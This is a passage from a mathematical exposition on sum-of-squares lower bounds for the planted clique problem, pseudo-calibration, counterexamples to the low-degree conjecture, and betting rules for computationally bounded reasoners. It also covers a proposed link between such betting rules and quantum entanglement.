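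Meka, Potechin and Wigderson (2015), in *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique*, gave the first sum-of-squares lower bound for the problem. They used nearly the same estimates and showed that they pass every test at degree d for k up to about n^(1/d). Deshpande and Montanari raised the limit at degree 4 from n^(1/4) to n^(1/3), and Jonathan Kelner found a polynomial like the one above which shows that the uncorrected estimates fail beyond that limit. Hopkins, Kothari and Potechin (2015), in *SoS and Planted Clique*, and Raghavendra and Schramm (2015), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Planted Clique in the Degree-4 SOS Program*, then independently corrected the estimates so that they pass at degree 4 for k almost up to √n.

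Correcting the estimates by hand was not practical at degree 6, because many more families of polynomials needed a correction and each correction created new families whose squares had negative estimates.

### One condition that determines every correction

Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, replaced these repairs with a single requirement. In their game, Alice hides a clique in a random graph and sends the graph to Bob, who estimates a quantity that depends on the clique. Bob is calibrated if his estimates have the same average as the true values over many rounds. For x₁₇, he can achieve this by finding the clique each time or by always answering k/n.

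Pseudo-calibration is more demanding. The quantity may depend on the graph as well as on the clique, and Bob's estimates must have the right average even when Alice sends him purely random graphs. In symbols, the condition is

average of Ẽ[f(G, x)] over random graphs G = average of f(G, x) over graphs G with a hidden clique x,

for every simple function f. An observer with unlimited computing power would fail this test, because she would see that the random graphs contain no such clique. A limited observer who can't tell the two kinds of graph apart has no reason to give them different estimates on average.

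A simple function is a weighted sum of terms x_S·χ_T. Here S is a set of at most d vertices, and x_S is the product of their variables. T is a set of pairs of vertices, and χ_T is the product of the signs Gᵢⱼ for those pairs. Together, S and T may involve at most τ vertices, where τ is a fixed limit. The condition then leads to a formula:

1. Hide the clique by including each vertex independently with probability k/n, the version that *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) uses.
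2. Find the average of x_S·χ_T in this model. If every vertex in S and T is in the clique, all the signs are +1 and the term equals 1. If a vertex of S is missing, x_S is 0. If all of S is in the clique but a vertex of T is not, at least one sign in χ_T is still a fair coin, so the average is 0. The average is therefore (k/n)^v, where v is the number of vertices that S and T involve together.
3. On purely random graphs, the average of χ_T·χ_U is 1 if T and U are the same set and 0 otherwise. Any function of the graph is therefore a sum of terms χ_T, and the coefficient of each is the average of the function times χ_T.
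4. Apply this to Ẽ[x_S] as a function of the graph. By the condition, its coefficient for χ_T must be (k/n)^v. Set the coefficient to 0 when v is above τ.

The result is

Ẽ[x_S] = Σ (k/n)^v · χ_T(G),

where the sum runs over all sets T for which v is at most τ.

In the estimate for vertex 17 alone, the term without any pairs is k/n. The terms for single pairs that include vertex 17 add (k/n)² times the difference between its numbers of neighbours and non-neighbours. If vertex 17 has n/2 + √n neighbours, this difference is about 2√n, so the terms so far add up to (k/n)(1 + 2k/√n). This matches the update that Bayes' rule gave for its number of neighbours. Terms whose three pairs form a triangle similarly adjust the estimate for the number of triangles, and other terms do so for every other pattern within the limit.

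For a group S, adding pairs inside S to T doesn't change v, so we can factor the product of 1 + Gᵢⱼ over all pairs in S out of the sum. This product is 0 unless S is a clique, so the reasoner rules out any group with a missing edge. If we keep only the terms whose pairs lie inside S, we get the estimates of Feige and Krauthgamer. The other terms supply the corrections that researchers had been trying to add by hand.

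The limit τ is essential because without it, Ẽ[1] would be the graph's likelihood under the hidden-clique model divided by its likelihood under the random model, which is close to 0 for almost every random graph. With a suitable limit, Ẽ[1] is close to 1 but not exactly 1. For a million vertices and k = 100, the single-pair terms typically move it by about 0.007. Barak and colleagues correct for this by dividing all the estimates by Ẽ[1].

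Pseudo-calibration also works for parity equations. If we hide an assignment instead of a clique, it gives exactly the estimates that Grigoriev constructed. Those estimates make each product of variables either certain or completely open. In the clique problem, however, every edge weakly affects the estimates for all the vertices, so the reasoner can't treat the rest of the graph as independent of what she has seen.

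### Why the squares are difficult

The condition guarantees that squares have nonnegative estimates on average. If f is simple enough, the average of Ẽ[f²] over random graphs equals the average of f² over graphs with a hidden clique, which can't be negative. But the reasoner holds beliefs about one graph, and a bookmaker may study that graph before he chooses his polynomial. The proof must therefore show that, on almost every random graph, no polynomial he can choose has a square with a negative estimate.

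The moment matrix has about n^(d/2) rows, but only about n²/2 coin tosses determine all its entries. The entries therefore depend on one another, so the theorem about random signs that settled the degree-2 case no longer applies.

Each entry of the moment matrix has a row set I and a column set J, and is a sum over small patterns T. Barak and colleagues cut every pattern at the smallest sets of vertices that separate I from J, which gives a left, a middle and a right part. If the three parts could vary independently, the matrix would be a product LQLᵀ, where Lᵀ is L with rows and columns exchanged. Such a product has no negative eigenvalue if Q has none. But the product also includes cases where the parts share vertices outside the cuts, which can't happen in a real pattern. The resulting error is too large to ignore, so they factor it in the same way and repeat this with each new error until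 what remains is negligible. Much of the paper shows that the corrections to Q shrink fast enough.

Their theorem is that, for some constant c and almost every random graph on n vertices, a pseudo-expectation of degree d describes a clique of size

n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)).

For any fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows. So no fixed-degree proof can show that large random graphs have no clique of size n^0.49. The earlier bounds became weaker as the degree rose, so they did not rule out detecting cliques as small as n^0.01 at some fixed degree. The theorem also covers degrees that grow more slowly than log n. At degree log n, the computation takes about as long as exhaustive search.

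The exponent approaches 1/2 very slowly. The paper doesn't give a value for c, but suppose it were 1, with logarithms to base 2. At degree 4 and a million vertices, the theorem would then guarantee belief in a clique of only 2 vertices. The guaranteed size would exceed that of the largest natural clique only in graphs with more than about 100 billion vertices.

The theorem is directly about proofs that a random graph has no large clique, but it also limits how useful partly coherent beliefs are for finding a hidden clique. Even when a clique is present, the reasoner can form acceptable beliefs from the random part of the graph alone, and these contain no information about which vertices are in the clique.

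*Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (Potechin and Rajendran, 2020) developed the argument into a general method for problems that compare random data with data containing a hidden structure. The method still requires a suitable way to hide the structure. Researchers have since proved lower bounds for some problems by starting from hidden structures that simple statistics can detect.

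### From one method to every efficient observer

Barak's aim extends beyond sum of squares. Some algorithms give better answers the longer they run, and he suggests treating their state partway through a run as a description of the knowledge gained so far. If one such algorithm were the best possible for a problem, its state might describe the knowledge of every observer with the same data and similar computing power. The probability of 1.2 in 10,000 for vertex 17 would then describe what all those observers know about that vertex.

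Samuel Hopkins, who helped prove the 2016 theorem, made the most precise claim of this kind in his 2018 doctoral thesis. It concerns the simpler task of telling whether data are purely random or contain a hidden structure. The degree-D advantage measures how well polynomials of degree at most D in the data can do this. Each polynomial's score is the difference between its average values in the two cases, divided by its standard deviation on random data. The advantage is the highest such score.

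The advantage already appears in the formula for pseudo-calibration as the standard deviation of Ẽ[1] over random graphs, apart from the exact rule for cutting off the sum. Merrill and Tsilivis give a rough calculation for the planted clique in which patterns on v vertices contribute about (k²/n)^v to the square of the advantage. As v increases, these contributions shrink if k is below √n and grow if k is above it, which matches where the known efficient methods stop working.

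For graphs, Hopkins's low-degree conjecture has three conditions:

- The random data come from independent fair coin tosses, one for each pair of vertices.
- The distribution with the hidden structure treats all vertex labels alike.
- The advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0.

Suppose we add noise by replacing each edge or missing edge, with some fixed probability, with the result of a new coin toss. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time test can then distinguish the two cases with an error that tends to 0. Under a broader version, if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, distinguishing them takes time about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

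Hopkins required noise because Gaussian elimination can solve some noiseless problems that the conjecture would otherwise predict to be hard. Many researchers came to rely on the conjecture because the advantage is usually easy to compute and the predictions matched the best known algorithms on many problems. But the conjecture was unproven, so its predictions were only evidence about hardness.

### The counterexamples

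Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted the version of the conjecture for real-valued data. Their counterexample works because a single real number can store a long message in its digits, and Hopkins's noise replaces a few numbers but leaves the rest unchanged. They proposed adding a little noise to every number instead, which blocks the counterexample.

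The second example uses bits and shows why the symmetry condition matters. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, called a codeword, so that a receiver can recover the message even if some bits change. In the example's code, any small group of bits in a random codeword looks like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But a polynomial-time decoder can tell a noisy codeword from a random string, because it recovers the codeword from the first and almost never finds a codeword close to the second. The example breaks the symmetry condition because the decoder depends on the position of each bit.

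*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that satisfies the symmetry condition. The construction starts with a random polynomial over a finite field with about n elements. Half the vertices each receive a random point of the field and the polynomial's value there. Each of these vertices encodes both in binary through its edges to about 2 log₂ n special vertices. All other edges are random, and a final shuffle of the vertices hides which ones are special.

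If ε is the noise level, any group of fewer than about n^(1−6ε) edges looks completely random, so the advantage is zero up to that degree. The broader conjecture therefore predicts that distinguishing these graphs from random ones takes nearly exponential time. Buhai and his co-authors give a test that tries every ordered choice of special vertices. For each choice, it reads off the points and values and runs a decoding algorithm, which can find the polynomial even when noise has corrupted most of the values.

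On a million vertices there are 40 special ones, so the test has about 10²⁴⁰ choices to try. The test is useless in practice, but its running time of n^(O(log n)), called quasi-polynomial, grows far more slowly than the conjecture allows. The example refuted the broader conjecture about running times, but not the claim about polynomial-time tests in Hopkins's original statement.

Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refutes that claim too. Each vertex receives a hidden string of bits of length proportional to log n. A fixed list of low-degree polynomials, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, turns each string into a longer one. A random rule, linear in each of the two longer strings, then decides whether two vertices share an edge. Mao chooses the strings so that, in any small group of vertex pairs, each pair shares an edge independently with probability 1/2. The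 advantage is zero up to a degree of order (log n)^(r−1), where r can be any whole number from 3 up. This degree is higher than the conjecture requires.

To detect the structure, Mao's test picks about √n vertices and a small set of anchor vertices, proportional in number to log n. For each of the √n vertices, it lists one bit per anchor, recording whether the two are linked, and all products of up to a certain number of these bits. It then uses elimination to check whether the lists are linearly dependent. In a random graph, they are almost certainly independent. In the constructed graph, they must be dependent, because each product is a polynomial of limited degree in the vertex's hidden string, and the space of such polynomials has far fewer than √n dimensions.

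Noise spoils many of the lists, but enough remain intact for a dependence to survive. The test takes time of order n², about as long as reading the graph. It works only when the noise is below some small fixed level. That is enough to refute the conjecture, which was that the problem is hard at every fixed level.

Mao used OpenAI's ChatGPT models to help develop the proofs and then checked every proof independently. The argument is short and relies on two earlier theorems about polynomial codes, so other specialists should be able to check it quickly.

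The examples differ in which conditions they meet:

| Example | Treats labels alike | Random data are independent coins | Tolerates noise | Time to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary code of Holmgren and Wein | No | Yes | Yes | Polynomial |
| Hidden polynomial of Buhai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | n^(O(log n)) |
| Mao's graphs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Order n² |

Specialists built all three examples for the purpose, so natural problems might still obey the conjecture. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It studies a special case of a standard problem in statistics, detecting that some of the data points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The low-degree method predicts that this case is hard, but the paper gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm for it that also tolerates noise. The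 problem falls outside Hopkins's exact statement because the random data do not have independent coordinates, but researchers do apply the method to problems of this kind.

The usual defence of the reasoner's beliefs about parity equations is that noise defeats elimination, but another result shows that noise alone doesn't make those beliefs reasonable. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) constructs noisy parity systems that a polynomial-time algorithm can handle, although the low-degree method suggests that they take exponential time. The groups of variables in these systems are chosen rather than drawn at random, so random noisy systems may still be hard.

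Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, defends low-degree predictions in cases where only a fragile algorithm does better. He argues that the predicted threshold marks the limit of robust methods, which may matter more than the true limit. This argument accounts well for elimination and the lattice method for hidden directions, but it doesn't cover the tests of Mao or of Buhai and his co-authors, which still work when noise replaces a fixed fraction of the data.

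### What survives

The 2016 theorem about sum of squares is proved without the conjecture, so none of the counterexamples affects it. The counterexamples concern low-degree polynomials and don't include pseudo-expectations, so they don't show how a sum-of-squares reasoner would do on the same data. They refute the general rule that when simple statistics fail, every efficient observer fails too.

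Parts of the rule are provable. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) shows that it holds when the data are a list of n bits whose order doesn't matter, so that only the number of 1s can carry information. If low-degree polynomials can't distinguish such a list from coin tosses, then no test can once noise is added, even with unlimited computing power.

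The result is weaker for tables of real numbers, which are closer to graphs. It rules out any test that counts copies of one pattern of fixed size, with each copy weighted by the product of its entries. Ruling out the best current methods, which use eigenvalues, would require a similar result for patterns whose size grows like log n.

Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude hidden algebraic structure that an efficient test can still detect after noise is added, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem. Buhai and colleagues doubt that any single manageable criterion will describe all efficient algorithms. They advise particular caution with new problems, such as those cryptographers invent, where a low-degree calculation may be almost the only evidence of hardness.

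The case for hardness is much stronger for the planted clique. Nothing in the graph is known to have the algebraic structure that these tests exploit, and more than two decades of attempts have produced no efficient method for cliques well below √n. Buhai and his co-authors regard that record as perhaps the strongest evidence that the problem is hard. It is also the best reason to think that an efficient observer can't improve much on the estimate of 1.2 in 10,000 for vertex 17.

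## Betting only on what can be checked

The estimate for vertex 17 is defensible because nobody knows an efficient way to improve on it. Betting rules can allow the same defence by holding a bettor responsible only for mistakes she could have found. In *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017) work out such rules and show that the beliefs these rules allow are pseudo-expectations.

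### Five rules, and two weaker ones

They start from a later form of de Finetti's theory, due to Peter Williams and Peter Walley. Instead of naming prices, the bettor lists the gambles that she accepts. Buying a ticket X for 3 means accepting X − 3, and selling it for 3 means accepting 3 − X. Five rules make her list coherent:

1. She accepts every gamble that can't lose.
2. She refuses every gamble that is sure to lose.
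3. If she accepts a gamble, she accepts every positive multiple of it.
4. If she accepts two gambles, she accepts their sum.
5. If she accepts g + δ for every positive δ, however small, she accepts g.

The rules allow her to have no opinion. Suppose she will risk 0.1 to win 1 on either side of a coin, and accepts only the bets that follow from that. She must then buy a ticket that pays 1 on tails if the price is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and sell one if the price is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. She behaves like someone who has a set of probability distributions and accepts a gamble when its average payoff is at least zero under all of them.

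To follow the first two rules, she has to know the sign of every gamble. With two outcomes she can look at both, but suppose the gamble depends on two unknown real numbers and pays

4x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂ − 3x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

Every term is a product of two of the expressions x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The term x₁²x₂² can arise in two ways, as x₁² times x₂² or as the square of x₁x₂, so a free number t sets the division between them. The gamble is a sum of squares if some value of t leaves this table without negative eigenvalues:

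| | x₁² | x₁x₂ | x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁²** | 4 | 2 | −t |
| **x₁x₂** | 2 | 2t − 3 | 0 |
| **x₂²** | −t | 0 | 5 |

Any t from about 2.15 to 4 works. Setting t = 4 gives the form in the paper, (2x₁² + x₁x₂ − 2x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂ + x₂²)². A sum of squares is never negative, so she can't lose and should accept the gamble.

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, but searching for a table of this kind is a semidefinite program. Benavoli and colleagues therefore consider only gambles that are polynomials up to some fixed degree. They keep the last three rules and replace the first two:

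- She must accept every gamble that is a sum of squares.
- She must refuse every gamble whose negative is a strictly positive sum of squares.

### A sure gain that she may refuse

The new rules don't require her to accept

g = x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 1) + 1,

although g always pays. For a given value of x₁²x₂², the payoff is lowest when x₁² and x₂² are equal, and a little calculus then shows that it is never below 26/27. But g is not a sum of squares. It has no terms such as x₁⁶ or x₁⁴, and this means that each polynomial we square could contain only a constant, x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂². From these, the term x₁²x₂² can arise only as the square of x₁x₂, so its coefficient can't be negative, whereas in g it is −1.

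Hilbert also showed in 1888 that this can't happen in exactly three cases: when the polynomial has only one variable, when its degree is 2, and when it has two variables and degree 4. The first gamble falls under the third case, but g doesn't, because its degree is 6.

With one variable, then, the weaker rules can give the bettor the same results as the exact theory. Benavoli and colleagues tried them on 22 call options on the S&P 500 share index. They treated these as 44 gambles that someone in the market accepts, one purchase and one sale for each option. For example, traders would buy one option at 53.3 and sell it at 53.8. The only unknown is the value of the index a month later. In a numerical check, the limits on the probability that the index would pass a given level agreed with those of the exact theory.

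### Prices from a semidefinite program

Suppose the bettor has accepted gambles g₁, …, gₘ. Her buying price for a new gamble h is the largest λ₀ for which

h − λ₀ − (λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ)

is a sum of squares, for some numbers λ₁, …, λₘ that are not negative. At that price the trade is a combination of gambles she already accepts plus one that she can certify, so she must accept it. Her selling price for h is minus her buying price for −h. The unknowns are the λ's and the entries of a table like the one above, so finding the price is a semidefinite program.

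For example, suppose she prices x₁ and x₂ at 0 and their squares at 1, and will trade in either direction. To price x₁x₂, she can use

x₁x₂ + 1 = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²).

The first term on the right is a square and she accepts the other two, so she must pay at least −1 for x₁x₂, meaning she must take it if someone also gives her 1. The same argument with (x₁ − x₂)² gives a selling price of 1.

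Every semidefinite program has a dual, a second program that bounds the same number from the other side. Here the dual is a search over linear rules L that assign each polynomial a value. L must give the polynomial 1 the value 1 and must not give a negative value to any gamble she accepts. Since she accepts all squares, L is a pseudo-expectation. Her buying price for h is the lowest value that any such L gives it. In the example, the moment matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when L(x₁x₂) lies between −1 and 1, which are again her two prices.

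The exact theory is the same, except that she accepts all nonnegative gambles, so L must be an average under a genuine distribution. Weakening the first rule therefore turns her set of distributions into a set of pseudo-expectations.

The difference can be very large. For the gamble g, Benavoli and colleagues give a pseudo-expectation with L(x₁⁴x₂²) = L(x₁²x₂⁴) = 17 and L(x₁²x₂²) = 66, so that

L(g) = 17 + 17 − 66 + 1 = −31.

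Other pseudo-expectations give g even lower values. Subtracting a constant from g doesn't change the coefficient −1 that keeps it from being a sum of squares, so no price is low enough to oblige her to buy. If she knows that x₁ and x₂ lie in some bounded region, a high enough degree does give her such a price. Mihai Putinar proved that, under mild conditions, every polynomial that is strictly positive on such a region has a certificate built from squares and the constraints that define the region. As the degree rises, her buying prices increase towards the exact ones.

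### Who can take her money

Under the weaker rules, a bookmaker who wants a sure profit has to find a gamble that loses in every outcome but that the reasoner can't certify as losing. If she accepts one, the third rule lets him multiply the stakes by as much as he likes. Whether she accepts any such gamble depends on how she arrived at her list.

Suppose her first gambles are coherent by the exact standard, and she uses the semidefinite program to decide which others to accept. A bettor with the same first gambles and unlimited computing power would accept everything she accepts, and would never accept a sure loss. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the limited bettor's buying price is never above the unlimited bettor's. So nobody can guarantee a profit from her, and her limits only make her miss some bargains, such as getting g for nothing.

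The reasoner is exposed to a sure loss if she both buys and sells at the values of a single pseudo-expectation. At a price of −31 for g, she would pay the bookmaker 31 to accept a ticket on g and would then owe him at least another 26/27. She is also exposed if the gambles she starts with conflict in a way she can't detect, as they do when she accepts every equation in a random parity system.

Benavoli and colleagues hold that a bettor isn't irrational for accepting a losing gamble if she can't compute that it loses. This is a reasonable reply to de Finetti's argument. A sure loss reflects badly on the bettor because she could have discovered it from her own prices, without learning anything about the world. If discovering it would take longer than the age of the universe, the loss is bad luck rather than a sign of irrationality.

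But the rules also excuse a bettor for missing things she could easily have checked. NP-hardness describes how the work grows over a whole family of polynomials, and it doesn't make any particular polynomial hard to check. A few lines of school algebra show that g is positive, so a bettor who pays 31 to get rid of it can hardly blame a lack of computing power. The parity equations raise the same problem, because Gaussian elimination finds the contradiction in seconds. Being unable to certify something with squares is an excuse only if she had no other feasible way to check it.

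She could also have declined to trade. The rules never force her to name a single price, and when she is unsure, she can protect herself by leaving a gap between her buying and selling prices. If she knows that her estimates may not fit any probability distribution and still buys and sells at them with any bookmaker, she is taking an avoidable risk. But a bettor who accepts only certified gains can't act on anything she has learned. Once she accepts gambles based on what she has learned, she may be unable to rule out a hidden conflict among them.

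The bookmaker can be almost certain of winning at least one ticket's price, even without finding a refutation, if the bettor pays 1 for a ticket on each clause of a large random 3-SAT formula with enough clauses. If she knows that the formula was generated randomly, she can make the same calculation, which gives her good reason to doubt that all the clauses are true. Her defence is strongest when she has no such information and no known efficient method would reveal the mistake.

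### How incoherent is she?

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's rate of incoherence, the measure they proposed for the person who bets on a digit of π, keeps de Finetti's standard and asks how badly a bettor violates it. By this measure, any sure loss counts against her, whether or not she could have found it. The two approaches can rank the same bettors very differently:

| Bettor | Passes the squares test at her degree? | Guaranteed loss per ticket |
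|---|---|---|
| Believes that 101 coins split evenly; bookmaker bets on every pair | Yes | About 0.00005 |
| Believes a large random parity system with ten equations per variable | Yes | Almost certainly at least 0.3 |
| Sells for 0.99 a ticket that always pays 1 | No | 0.01 |

The first two bettors both pass the squares test, though one loses thousands of times as much per ticket as the other. The third fails because the loss, though small, is obvious. So a rate measures how much an error could cost, while the squares test checks whether the bettor could have found the error with the method allowed to her.

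The squares test is more practical for a bettor who wants to improve, because she can run it herself and see which square she has mispriced, while her exact rate may be too hard to compute. But when an outsider can compute the rate, it is better evidence of whether to trust her prices. A good assessment of a limited bettor would use both, because passing the squares test doesn't show how large her remaining errors are.

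### Other ways to check a gamble

The argument also works for gambles other than squares. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, allow any class of nonnegative gambles that an algorithm can recognise in polynomial time, as long as sums and positive multiples of its members stay in the class. The bettor must accept every gamble in the class and refuse those whose negatives lie strictly inside it. They call a list that obeys these rules P-coherent. A list fails to be P-coherent exactly when the bettor can derive from it the gamble −1, which loses 1 whatever happens. Such a derivation is the refutation from the earlier sections, restated in terms of bets.

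To complete the parallel with logic, they also require that adding a large enough constant to any gamble puts it in the class. A bettor who accepts −1 must then accept every gamble, just as a contradiction in logic implies every sentence. Squares fail this condition when the variables are unbounded, because −x₁² plus any constant is negative for large enough x₁.

The new example concerns unknown probabilities θ₁, θ₂, and so on, that add up to 1. The bettor certifies a polynomial of degree d by writing it as a sum of products of d of these probabilities, with no negative coefficients, which requires only linear programming. With three or more probabilities, she can't certify θ₁² − θ₁θ₂ + θ₂² at any degree. Her buying price for it is −1/2 at degree 2, and it approaches 0 as the degree rises but never reaches it. A bettor who uses squares can certify this polynomial immediately, because it equals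 (θ₁ − θ₂/2)² + ¾θ₂², but she will miss other polynomials that are never negative.

### Two coins that always match

The paper uses these blind spots to build a strange pair of coins. A bettor considers the four joint results of tossing a left and a right coin. Their probabilities are unknown to her, and at degree 2 she prices the products of these probabilities as follows:

- The square of the probability of two heads has price 1/3, and so does the square of the probability of two tails.
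- The product of the probabilities of the two mixed results has price 1/6.
- All other products have price 0.

No price is negative, so she passes the test. Let l be the left coin's chance of landing heads and r the right coin's. Adding up her prices gives 1/2 for each of l, r and lr, and 1/3 for each of l² and r².

We now give the coins to two people in different places. When the left coin lands heads, the bettor multiplies her estimates by l and rescales, so her new estimate for r is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. After tails, it is 0, so she is certain that the coins will match.

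The bettor expects the left and right coins always to match, but she expects two tosses of the left coin to differ a third of the time, because she gives two heads in a row probability 1/3 and two tails 1/3. No probability distribution over the values of l and r could produce both expectations. Ordinarily, a common cause could explain why the two coins match, such as someone drawing either two double-headed coins or two double-tailed ones from a bag. But then two tosses of the left coin would also always match.

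The correlation resembles entanglement, the quantum phenomenon in which two separated particles give results that no such hidden values can explain. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a theory about ordinary coins can produce entanglement if it limits what the bettor can check.

No real coins could behave like this, because the bettor's estimate for (l − r)² is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3, and a square can't be negative. She is therefore not a sum-of-squares reasoner, and someone who checked squares would reject her prices immediately. The strange correlation comes from the choice of a weak test rather than a shortage of computing time, since checking squares also takes little computation.

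### Is quantum theory a theory of this kind?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) argue in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics* that quantum theory is P-coherent betting, and that its paradoxes appear when we judge it by the standard of a bettor with unlimited computing power.

The state of a particle with n levels is a list of n complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1. The paper treats these numbers as the unknown outcome of a gamble. For one particle, a gamble is a real-valued polynomial in which each term multiplies one of the numbers by its own complex conjugate or that of another. For several particles, gambles are sums of products of such polynomials, one for each particle. To certify a gamble, the bettor writes it as a sum of squared sizes |p|², where each p is a weighted sum of products of one number from each particle. The paper calls this a Hermitian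 sum of squares.

The dual object is again a table of estimates, and it has no negative eigenvalues. Its diagonal adds up to 1 because the bettor values the constant gamble 1 at 1. Physicists call such a table a density matrix and use it as the standard description of a quantum state. The value it gives to a gamble agrees with Born's rule, the quantum-theory formula for predicting average results.

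For a single particle, every gamble that never loses has a certificate, so every density matrix matches some genuine distribution over the particle's states, and quantum and classical probability agree. With two or more particles, some gambles that never lose have no certificate, and deciding whether a gamble ever loses is NP-hard. The paper proves that a density matrix is entangled exactly when a bettor using it accepts a gamble that loses for every combination of separate states for the particles. Such a matrix fits no genuine distribution over separate states, though it can fit a distribution with some negative probabilities.

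For two particles with two levels each, and states (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), the paper gives a gamble that equals

−2(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)²

when all four numbers are real. When they are complex, it is −2 times a sum of four squares of this type. No pair of separate states can make it pay more than 0, yet a standard entangled state gives it the value 1.

Physicists test for entanglement with a similar gamble, named CHSH after its four inventors. One experimenter chooses between measurements A₁ and A₂ on the first particle, and another chooses between B₁ and B₂ on the second. Each result is +1 or −1. If all four results had definite values in advance, the quantity

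A₁(B₁ − B₂) + A₂(B₁ + B₂)

could never exceed 2, because one bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Quantum theory allows an average of 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found averages above 2. John Bell's theorem is usually taken to mean that the particles lack definite properties before measurement or that a distant measurement can affect them. For Benavoli and colleagues, the puzzle arises only because we expect the density matrix to describe a classical distribution.

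### What the theorems leave unexplained

The mathematical connection is sound, and it gives entanglement a clear meaning, as a disagreement between two standards of coherence. Limits on computing power may explain the disagreement, but that is much less certain.

CHSH is a difficult case for the claim. Its classical limit of 2 takes two lines to prove, so the difficulty of computing the gamble's sign can't be why experiments exceed it. The paper's own example has the same problem. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the complex numbers into real and imaginary parts reveals the gamble's sign, and that a polynomial-time method can check real sums of squares too. Bettors with that method would refuse the gamble, but nature behaves as though the gamble were acceptable. Benavoli and colleagues leave open why Hermitian squares should be the right certificates for describing nature,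 but suggest that they may lead to smaller optimisation problems or be the smallest class of certificates that is still expressive enough.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the density matrix, but its number of rows doubles with each added two-level particle, reaching about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. A universe that used this method to save computation would still need an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

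The derivation assumes much of quantum theory from the start, including complex states and the permitted gambles. The paper says it is not trying to prove that quantum theory is the only theory that satisfies its two postulates, coherence and efficient computation, and its coin example shows that other theories do too. The postulates therefore can't by themselves explain why the world is quantum, although the paper even describes the microscopic world as a device that solves sum-of-squares problems.

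There are other accounts of how quantum probability differs from classical probability. In the 1930s Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann argued that quantum events obey a different logic from ordinary ones. Some physicists have worked with negative probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues regard both the different logic and the negative probabilities as consequences of limited computation. Other betting accounts of quantum theory came before theirs. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) cites several, including one by Itamar Pitowsky.

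The closest rival is QBism, which also treats a quantum state as a person's betting commitments. Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, who helped develop it, keep classical coherence and add a further rule. They imagine a special measurement with n² possible results, which nobody performs. Let qᵢ be the probability of result i in that measurement, and r(j|i) the probability that a real measurement would give result j after i. Under classical probability, result j of the real measurement would have probability Σ qᵢ r(j|i). Fuchs and Schack show that the quantum rule is instead

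pⱼ = Σ [(n + 1)qᵢ − 1/n] r(j|i).

With two levels, the weight in the square brackets is 3qᵢ − 1/2. If the imagined results have probabilities 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the weights are −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The weights add up to 1, but the first is negative, as in the weighted sums for the three coins.

Fuchs and Schack describe this rule as an addition to coherence that we learn from experience, and they don't try to derive it from the threat of a sure loss. Their account is therefore less ambitious, but it avoids the difficulty over CHSH, because a rule learned from experience doesn't have to be the best that a limited bettor could do.

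## Deducing bounds on probabilities from partial data

In earlier examples, the reasoner often held beliefs about something impossible, such as an even split of 101 coins. The same calculations are useful when a real probability distribution exists but she knows only a few facts about it. A doctor may know how common two symptoms are without knowing how often they occur together. The squares test limits how often they could occur together, though it doesn't determine the exact frequency.

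### Two statements with probability 0.9

Suppose two statements each have probability 0.9, and the reasoner wants to know how likely it is that both are true. Each is false with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.2, and the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. The probability that both are true also can't be above 0.9, and every value from 0.8 to 0.9 is possible.

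To approach this with squares, let x be 1 if the first statement is true and 0 if it is false, and define y in the same way for the second. The reasoner knows that x² = x and y² = y, and that x and y each average 0.9. Her unknown is p, the estimate for xy. At degree 2 she can use

Ẽ[(x + y − 1.8)²] = 0.09 + 0.09 + 2(p − 0.81) = 2p − 1.44.

Suppose a reasoner gives each of two events probability 0.9. Let x and y be 1 if the first and second event happen, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and let p be her estimate of xy, the probability that both happen. Then x and y each have variance 0.09, and their covariance is p − 0.81. Her estimate of a square can't be negative. Her estimate of (x + y − 1.8)² is the variance of x + y, which is 0.18 + 2(p − 0.81), so p is at least 0.72. Her estimate of (x − y)² is 1.8 − 2p, so p is at most 0.9. No other square of degree 2 narrows this range.

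If p were 0.72, each statement would be true without the other with probability 0.18, so the probability that both are false would be 1 − 0.72 − 0.18 − 0.18 = −0.08. At degree 4 she can rule this out, because (1 − x)(1 − y) is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. Her estimate of a square can't be negative, and her estimate of this one is p − 0.8, so she gets the exact bound of 0.8. She could also have reached 0.8 at degree 2 by adding the premise that (1 − x)(1 − y) is never negative, but she would have had to think of that premise herself.

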